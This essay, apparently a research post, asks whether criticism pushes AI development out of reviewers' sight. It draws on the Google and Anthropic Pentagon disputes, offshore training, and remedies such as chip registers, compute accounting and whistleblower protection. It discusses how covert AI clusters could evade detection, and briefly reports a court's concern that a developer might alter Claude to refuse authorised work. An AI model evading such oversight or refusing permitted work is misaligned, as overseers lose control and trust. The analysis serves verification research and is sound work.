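In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should lead. Commerce and rivalry with China therefore look like the main causes. Criticism from staff had also become easier to ignore. In April 2024 Google had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

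In April 2026 Google signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner) describes an unsuccessful internal campaign to stop it, during which senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director had left over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal. She resigned in October.

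Google's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". These terms appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with people who had left Google or were leaving. One interviewee, the researcher Andreas Kirsch, thought Google could not veto what the Pentagon did with its models and knew little about it. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

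Google stopped the criticised work in 2018 but continued it in 2026. Outsiders now cannot see much of the work because the customer keeps its networks classified, not because Google was trying to escape its critics. The contract itself brought Google more critics.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main source for this account of what followed.

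On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress had created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. One of the reasons given in a four-page memo was that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

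Two courts have since disagreed about the motive. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos, which would be odd if it believed the company was a saboteur.

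In September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two votes to one, in a case about a designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

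Anthropic lost the contract because it would not accept the customer's terms, and the California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Criticism may have played a part in the wider ban, however. If the judge was right, the government responded to a critic much as Egypt responded to its human rights groups, by making criticism riskier instead of hiding what the critic had complained about. She also found that the penalties had discouraged others from speaking.

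The Pentagon then moved its classified work to other suppliers. About 90% of it had moved by September, including everything on Palantir's Maven system (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the official in charge, also gave a commercial reason, saying the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model in an industry where the leader can change every month.

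When the work moved to other suppliers, the contractual promise to observe Anthropic's two prohibitions was lost, but no reviewer lost sight of the work, because Anthropic had never been able to see it. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. It also had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. The case still seems to fit the conjecture in one respect, since a supplier objected and the work went to suppliers that had not.

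The dispute also led to disclosure, because Anthropic's lawsuit put the negotiations on the public record. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained through a separate lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Officials had blacked out large parts, and the only papers about classified networks were OpenAI's.

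### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

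The stated reason for the directive was security policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces it to a disagreement over a flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' safeguards. RUSI also sees the directive as part of a pattern in which Washington made a public example of Anthropic, so the earlier quarrel may have played some part. Public criticism of the models' safety was not the main pressure on Anthropic, and the company did not want to take them off the market.

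The effect on reviewers still matched the conjecture. For nineteen days, independent researchers could not test either model through ordinary access, and the wording would have excluded British government testers as well as Chinese spies. A government can therefore quickly remove a model from public view in the name of safety. It could use the same power to protect a favoured company from embarrassing test results, although nothing suggests that this happened here.

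### Training and data centres abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting the chips in other countries. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, usually leased from non-Chinese owners, and that the practice had grown since Washington tightened its rules in April.

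Export controls are the obvious reason Chinese companies have moved AI training abroad. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions, reportedly kept its training in China. It drew more foreign criticism in 2025 than almost any other Chinese developer, so if companies had moved to escape criticism, it should have been among the first to leave.

Moving training from China to Malaysia did not make the work harder to see, either. A company that trains a model in its own building in China deals mostly with its own staff and government. In Malaysia it has a foreign landlord, who knows how many chips it rents and for how long, and a host government under American pressure to monitor where the chips go. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting or trans-shipping high-performance American AI chips. The landlord may not know what the customer is training, but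 Western officials can probably question a Malaysian landlord more easily than a Chinese one.

American companies have gone abroad mainly for electricity and investment. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati firm G42. It is to use one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. The Gulf offered cheap energy, fast construction and state investment funds, and the US government wanted the region to buy American technology rather than Chinese. The partners advertised the project widely, so they do not appear to have been trying to hide it.

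Building in the Gulf also exposes the work to more governments. Chips in Abu Dhabi need American export licences, which can come with conditions on security and on who may use them. The host government controls the land and electricity, and its intelligence services are nearby. None of these officials reviews models on behalf of the public, and an authoritarian host is a poor substitute for an independent tester. Still, a developer that wanted fewer people to know about its work would usually do better to use a secure site in Texas.

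China's own policy could keep AI work at home rather than push it offshore. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use the models through a website or an app, and would exempt technology that is already open-source. Rivalry with the United States and fear of misuse explain the proposal better than criticism does. If it takes effect, Beijing will know more about Chinese models abroad, and some companies may keep their best models in China, where foreign reviewers see least.

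In the kind of shift the conjecture describes, an American developer facing hostile questions about its safety tests would start training in a country with no disclosure rules and stop mentioning the work. It would gain little from the move unless it also gave up European customers, because the EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

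### Criticism that brought disclosure

Some criticism has instead led to more disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. Google had called the release experimental, but after journalists and researchers complained, it published a short report in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its pledge. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a report on the model's dangerous capabilities the same month.

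Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar experience. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and researchers at rival laboratories criticised the company by name. In August it published a report on the model and, several months late, the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and either company might have published eventually anyway. But in both, the order of events is consistent with the company publishing the missing document because critics pointed out its absence. Complying took little work, since the company had already run most of the tests it had to report. Companies would be less likely to comply with a more burdensome demand, such as delaying a release by three months.

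Studies of whether companies keep their pledges are less encouraging. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had weak security or that it sensibly kept its security measures private, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. CIRIGHTS has a similar problem when disappearances go unreported.

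Public scoring doesn't always keep disclosure high either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford researchers helped found, gave developers an average of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, after the researchers had asked companies directly for information. In 2025 the average fell to about 41. Part of the fall came from harder questions and a different list of companies, but some of it was real. The index can't show whether critics caused the real decline. Competition had also become fiercer, which gives companies a reason to disclose less even if nobody is criticising them.

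All the evidence in these studies that criticism brings disclosure comes from work that was already partly visible. Critics could complain that Gemini 2.5 Pro's report was missing because the model was on sale, but they could not do the same for a model they had never heard of.

### Whether criticism is costly

Companies have more to fear from criticism than most repressive governments do, because their staff can resign and their customers can buy from a competitor. But Google's experience suggests that the harm varies. Thousands of signatures changed the company's mind in 2018, but a series of resignations did not in 2026. Google may also be able to limit the harm by keeping former staff quiet. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that people there feared for their careers. A confidentiality clause is much less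 severe than an arrest, but like Egypt's restrictions, it makes outsiders less likely to hear from those who know.

The US government has shown little sign that criticism of its military AI hurts it. In May 2026 the War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a press release that named eight companies whose models it would run on classified networks and described the aim as an "AI-first fighting force". Officials embarrassed by the arrangement would not have publicized it. Criticism may hurt governments more if they answer to hostile parliaments or depend on allies, and it might hurt the Pentagon too after a disaster that voters blamed on AI.

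### Whether a hidden channel can do the same work

The risk is greater than the analogy with repression suggests, because a government can move an AI model to a classified network unchanged, whereas disappearance is an imperfect substitute for killing and torture a poor one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. If critics stopped a public AI project, a government could therefore continue it in a military or classified program with the same software and chips, and sometimes the same engineers.

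Hidden channels can replace only part of what a company gains from releasing a model publicly. An unreleased model can write code and speed up research, but it earns no subscription revenue. Military sales bring in some money, but the model sold may differ from the one reviewers know. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the Pentagon wanted a system from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Tests of how often the public version refuses dangerous requests would reveal little about such a system.

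### Whether moving is cheaper

The two-tactic model, with reform added as a third choice, shows how cheap a move would have to be. Let p be the chance that critics notice the work where it is now, q the chance after a move, M the cost of moving and R the cost of reform. S is again the penalty. Moving beats ignoring the critics if M + qS < pS, and it beats reform if M + qS < R. Some penalty S can satisfy both conditions only if

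M / R < 1 − q / p.

To use invented numbers again, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than two-thirds as much as reform. If M is 1 and R is 3, the company ignores its critics when S is below 1.67, moves when S is between 1.67 and 6.67, and reforms when S is higher.

Concealment may also bring a heavier penalty than the original offence, because people who would forgive a weak safety test may not forgive a secret laboratory. If critics who found the hidden work could do twice as much damage, the limit in this example would fall from two-thirds to one-third. With M at 1 and R at 3, moving would then never be the best choice, whatever the size of the penalty.

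Moving into classified work has substantial known drawbacks. Anthropic was vetted for eighteen months to get its security clearance. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in twenty minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He was using the Pentagon's general AI platform, and classified ones may be better or worse. A company that moves also risks losing ordinary customers. In the appeals case, Anthropic presented evidence that its quarrel with the Pentagon could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, far more than the $200 million military agreement was worth. A company with that much to lose elsewhere can't easily rely on classified work alone.

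Companies can also change their pledges, an option the formula leaves out. Google changed its promise on weapons, and four leading developers changed their promises to pause. They all did so in published documents and got some bad press. A government that has joined a treaty against torture can't rewrite it, so it has more reason to hide a breach than a company that can amend its voluntary commitments and go on working in the open.

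Moving AI work into secret channels would be easier for governments than for companies. Governments already own classified networks, employ people with clearances and can order a contractor to stay silent. Secrecy is also normal in AI, which makes hiding easier for companies and governments alike. Developers routinely decline to discuss unreleased models, so their secrecy is not suspicious in itself, as it is when police officers take a prisoner away in an unmarked car.

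### Whether reviewers can follow

Outside reviewers mostly can't examine a model on a classified network, but others can still test it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and third-party cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. Weapons and other safety-critical systems have also had to meet formal military safety standards for decades.

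The dispute is about whether AI gets the same treatment. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China to justify military systems that fall short of those standards. They blame loose definitions and commercial pressure more than secrecy. If they are right, a model moved into military use could face weaker tests than its civilian version, but outsiders would struggle to prove this in any particular case.

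Secret work for a government can also follow public rules. RUSI contrasts the American early-access framework and its classified threshold with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand documents and test models are set out in published law. Both give a government access to a company's internal information, but only the European rules let outsiders check whether officials are using their powers properly.

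States may hide AI work because they fear attack, even if nobody criticizes it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealing facilities among the ways a state could protect advanced AI from sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. A state might therefore put a laboratory in a bunker to protect it from foreign missiles, and people could easily but wrongly attribute the decision to campaigners who had denounced the laboratory the year before.

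### Has criticism ever hidden AI work?

| Change | What mainly drove it | What outsiders could see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Project Maven, 2018 | Criticism from staff | New contractors, by name, but fewer objectors inside |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Commerce and rivalry with China | The new text, beside the old one |
| Pentagon replaces Claude, 2026 | Contract terms, with criticism or security fears behind the wider ban | Court papers, but no more of the military use than before |
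| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | Security policy | Neither model, for nineteen days |
| Chinese companies train abroad, 2025 | American export controls | Somewhat more, through foreign landlords |
| American-backed data centres in the Gulf | Power, money and diplomacy | The sites and their owners, but little about the work inside |

None of these is a documented case of criticism driving AI development out of reviewers' sight. Criticism did lead Google to leave Maven, but the work did not become more secret. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did hide something, but only briefly and not because of criticism.

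A closer parallel is how developers disclose their training data. In 2023 Meta listed the sources for its first Llama model, including a collection of pirated books. Authors sued that July, the same month Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only in general terms. Filings in the lawsuit, unsealed in January 2025, showed that staff had discussed a larger library of pirated books called LibGen and planned not to disclose using it. One document included a warning that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

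In Meta's case, the people involved wrote down that they feared exposure. No one has found such a record for most governments accused of switching to disappearances. But their main worry seems to have been legal liability, and they hid part of the model's training data rather than moving its development elsewhere. A court then forced the release of the documents. Later, a judge ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use on the evidence they had presented.

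The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence against such a shift than it would be in a field with better records. A developer that moved a project after press criticism would probably attribute the move to security or competition, if it disclosed the move at all, and might be partly right. Researchers would also need to know how much the company would have hidden without the criticism. They can sometimes estimate this baseline for disappearances from lists of the missing, but there is no comparable list of unannounced models.

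## How could reviewers notice or prevent a shift?

Without a list of unannounced models, reviewers who suspect a hidden AI project must look for other signs of it. They can also make hiding less worthwhile. In the two-tactic model, this means raising the chance of exposure or the penalty, making the hidden method harder or more expensive to carry out, or reducing what the abuser gains.

### Read all the abuses together

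If critics condemn killings but ignore disappearances, they never apply the penalty S to the hidden method. They can apply it to every method by judging all the abuses together.

Monitors catch some abuses more often than others, so adding up the recorded cases isn't enough. A careful reviewer would estimate the true total under several plausible detection rates, then look for independent evidence, such as morgue records, to choose between the estimates.

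The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In Schmidt's lottery study, reviews that covered every sort of right did not change how abusive governments were overall.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the system's weakest point, because a violator will choose that point. If reviewers would catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at undeclared ones, their overall chance of catching a violation is close to 10%.

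A reviewer could compare a developer's safety reports with its chip purchases, accounts and hiring. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared work makes sense for the company. For example, an AI developer's claim to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would warrant questions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes testing models for improvements that the declared work can't explain. Such improvements would justify an investigation but wouldn't be proof, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it.

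### Make visits hard to predict

Unannounced visits raise the chance of exposure, p. If inspectors choose a tenth of all police stations at random each month, a given station has a 72% chance of at least one visit in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). If they announce the same visits, they may find only what the police could not hide beforehand.

Most of the evidence comes from Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's 2016 study of 16 countries between 1985 and 2014, which the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned. According to APT's *Does torture prevention work?*, torture decreased in all 16 countries, and unannounced visits and private interviews with detainees help to reduce it.

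Carver reports in *Detention safeguards* that what police do in the first hours and days after an arrest affected torture more than anything else the study examined, even after allowing for democracy, wealth and conflict. The most useful safeguards include telling the family and giving the detainee an independent lawyer and doctor. Laws made a difference only where police followed them. Prosecuting torturers and monitoring prisons also helped, but less. Complaints bodies had no detectable effect on the amount of torture, though they may help individual victims.

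Carver also stresses the need to eliminate unofficial detention. Many of the countries had at some point evaded their own rules by holding people in unauthorised places. In Kyrgyzstan, which has a monitoring body, police delayed taking people into official custody and did not tell their families. Unannounced inspections of police stations will not find people held elsewhere. Party agents in Ghana likewise moved false registrations after observers arrived without warning. Surprise visits are therefore most useful alongside a rule that police may hold people only in registered places, which makes every unregistered detention a violation in itself.

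Governments can also reduce B, the value of the abuse to those who commit it. Police in the 16 countries mostly tortured people to get evidence, and torture declined where courts relied less on confessions and police had other sources, such as phone records in South Africa. Torture rose dramatically in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan after they lost many trained investigators when the Soviet Union collapsed.

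The ranking of measures is less certain than the finding that prevention works. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, notes that the study did not analyse how the measures affect one another. For example, a lawyer may be useful partly because a prosecutor will act on what the lawyer reports. APT adds that the study did not aim to evaluate the monitoring bodies that countries create under a UN protocol, and that only two of the countries had a working national body. Petersen also notes that the study left out ill-treatment that falls short of torture. If police had replaced beatings with cold cells and bad food, as B'Tselem describes in Israel, the change could have appeared as a success in the study's results.

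The closest AI equivalent of a custody register would be a register of advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips at randomly chosen data centres, and a cluster missing from the register would be a violation whatever it was used for. Inspectors could also be on site constantly. Scher suggests placing auditors inside the organisations most able to do restricted research, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

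### Make the state or developer show its records

The chance p is the product of the chances of detection, proof and attribution. For a disappearance, these might be 90%, 30% and 40%, which makes p about 11%. If a court presumed the state responsible unless the state could show otherwise, and this raised the chances of proof and attribution to 80% each, p would be about 58%. In the earlier example, where the penalty was 0.875, disappearance stopped being worthwhile for the state when p reached about 23%.

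In 1988, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found Honduras responsible for the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a student who vanished in 1981, although nobody could show directly what had happened to him. The court relied on evidence that officials had made 100 to 150 people disappear around that time and that his case fitted the pattern. It also held that a state cannot defend itself by citing a lack of evidence that only the state could supply.

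The UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances takes a similar approach. Reyes, Farbstein and colleagues, in *Harmonizing Legal Approaches to Enforced Disappearances*, welcome its willingness to shift the burden of proof, because the state may both be the suspect and hold the prison records. Weaver, in *Who Shall Bear This Burden?*, would go further. If an international body found that a state systematically failed to investigate disappearances, the state would have to answer for every later complaint unless it investigated effectively. Weaver accepts that this would cover some cases in which the state played no part, and thinks the extra damage to its reputation would be useful.

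That is risky because the presumption deters only if an innocent state can rebut it. Suppose it led to condemnation in 58% of cases when a government was guilty and 40% when it was innocent. Making someone disappear would then add only 18 percentage points to a government's risk of condemnation, too little to stop the government in the example. Some innocent states would struggle to rebut the presumption. More than 110,000 people have disappeared in Mexico, where criminal groups as well as officials are responsible. The committee estimated that the country's forensic services would need 120 years to identify the bodies already found.

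Weaver also concedes that international rulings have rarely led to prosecutions at home. Shifting the burden of proof makes it easier to blame a state, but someone still has to impose consequences.

AI developers hold nearly all the records of their own work, so the argument for shifting the burden to them is also strong. A company that had promised a test "where appropriate" and skipped it would have to explain why the test was not appropriate. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear agreements, other states may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. They suggest responding to ambiguous evidence with a request for clarification and a focused investigation before any penalties.

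An innocent developer would need a way to show that it has no secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one, called compute accounting. The developer declares what its chips did, reviewers rerun a sample of that work, and both sides see how much chip time remains unexplained. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 chips, which can work for 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If it can account for 6.5 million, the rest would keep about 970 chips busy all month. That could be enough for a small experiment, but it would be too little for a large training run on those chips.

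### Search beyond the declared sites

Compute accounting covers only the chips that reviewers know about. Nuclear inspectors learned the danger of such a limit in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha close to those they had been visiting.

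The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it must declare far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places other than those with declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force.

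These powers raise q, the chance of exposure after a move. In the earlier AI example, if q rose from 0.3 to 0.6, moving would be worthwhile only if it cost less than one-third as much as reform, rather than less than two-thirds.

The protocol's main weakness is that a country must consent to it. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021. The IAEA also depends on others for leads. According to Baker and colleagues, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

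Recent AI research has tried to design an equivalent. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. Three rely on equipment:

- security features inside AI chips, which would keep signed records of what the chips did;
- devices that sample the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, so that reviewers can compare them with the declared work.

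The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get round the equipment until researchers have done much more work on it. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Scher's catalogue lists 28 possible mechanisms for an agreement that would restrict AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising against such projects. The catalogue also includes lie detectors, though Scher acknowledges that scientists have not found them reliable for screening.

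### How large a hidden AI cluster could be

Investigators can set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster by counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as their rough upper limit.

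A cluster of a million chips is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, because at about one kilowatt per chip, including supporting equipment, it would draw a gigawatt, as much as the data centre planned in Abu Dhabi. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

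| Size (H100 equivalents) | Approximate power | Data centres of at least this power worldwide | What satellite images can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Nothing distinctive |

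In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every AI data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none of the four below that size. Power records also become less useful at around that size, because many ordinary businesses use a megawatt or less. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods.

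A large project doesn't need a large site. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that twenty such sites could supply 100,000 chips for one training run. Developers are getting better at training models across separate sites. Scher and Thiergart also use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

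They therefore recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than twenty plants make the advanced chips that matter, and only three companies make the special memory they use. If inspectors recorded each new chip on its way to a registered site, they would need to search only for older chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips should remain feasible as smaller amounts become a concern, while finding hidden sites becomes the hardest part of the problem.

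Chip tracking would not reveal small-scale research. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the technical advances behind two leading models. No known method could find every cluster that small. But researchers still need large experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, so a hidden group would eventually need more chips or help from someone who had them.

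### Protect the people who can see it

Syrian doctors and people with knowledge of the CIA's prisons exposed abuses that no inspector had found. Protecting such people makes every method of abuse more likely to be exposed, including ones that reviewers haven't thought of.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many insiders know about it. If each of n insiders has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give a 76% chance. A project known to 30 people would have a 14% chance. In practice, insiders' decisions are not independent, because one arrest or lawsuit can frighten all of them, as reprisals have done to human rights groups.

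Baker and colleagues propose that staff should be able to read some of what their employer has told reviewers, since they can't report a false declaration they have never seen. Reviewers would also meet staff regularly in person, so that a whistleblower's meeting would not stand out. Scher suggests financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For people reporting on a government, asylum for their whole family may be worth more than money.

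California's SB 53 already bars large developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers. This kind of protection will become less useful as models take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing and be able to report it. Builders and electricians will still know that a data centre exists, but perhaps not what its owner uses it for.

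### Secrets, consent and misuse

Inspections can expose secrets that reviewers are not supposed to see. A model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and a military site may hold secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Baker and colleagues suggest running an agreed test on encrypted data inside a secure part of the chip and releasing only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic. But today's hardware is probably not secure enough to protect such secrets from a hostile state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this purpose. The alternative is a separate computer room where the reviewer controls the machines and the developer controls what leaves the building.

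Military secrecy is harder to accommodate. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because verification there would be much harder. They also argue that inspecting chips is less intrusive than inspecting all data centres, most of which do no AI work. But a government that wants frontier AI for its armed forces may well reject both the advice and the chip inspections, and reviewers would then have to rely on intelligence and leaks.

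An even more basic problem is that the voluntary pledges on frontier AI give reviewers no right to enter a building, and most of the verification research assumes a treaty that does not exist. Even a legal right may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no country has ever used this power. In the meantime, governments of countries that export AI chips have more leverage, since they could make monitoring a condition of an export licence.

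Scher warns that governments could also use verification for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. A register of AI researchers, for example, would help secret police as well as honest inspectors. Limiting inspections to very large amounts of computing would reduce this danger, but the falling cost of training will make that limit harder to maintain.

### Public criticism or confidential review

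Public criticism works mainly through the penalty S. It can mobilise staff, customers, voters and other governments. Critics don't need the organisation's permission, and anyone can check whether their criticism is fair. Google and xAI published missing safety documents after public complaints, and Schoner's findings suggest that UN rulings help most when a lawyer or campaign group can publicise them. But criticism based only on visible work gives organisations more reason to hide what they do.

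Confidential review works mainly through p. A developer is more likely to show unfinished models and failed tests to a reviewer who won't publish them, and a prison governor may open more doors. The more of the work reviewers see, the fewer places there are to move it out of sight. But outsiders have to trust the reviewer, as they do with the American early-access framework, whose rules officials have withheld. Reviewers who depend on goodwill may also soften their judgements, as Park found among human rights organisations that dealt directly with abusive governments.

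Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture can visit any place of detention in its member countries, and it keeps its report confidential until the government agrees to publication. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the committee can issue a public statement without the government's consent. Its first such statement, in December 1992, was about torture by the Turkish police. A government therefore risks more embarrassment by obstructing the committee than by opening its cells and reforming.

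Reviewers of an AI developer could agree to keep its secrets but publish the rules of the review, the dates and extent of their access, and any refusal. They could give the developer a fixed time to correct a problem before disclosing that it exists. The developer would then be penalized less for showing reviewers a fault and more for hiding one. This would also require a reviewer whom the developer could not dismiss or overrule. OpenAI's outside testers don't meet that condition, because they need its approval to publish findings from pre-release testing.
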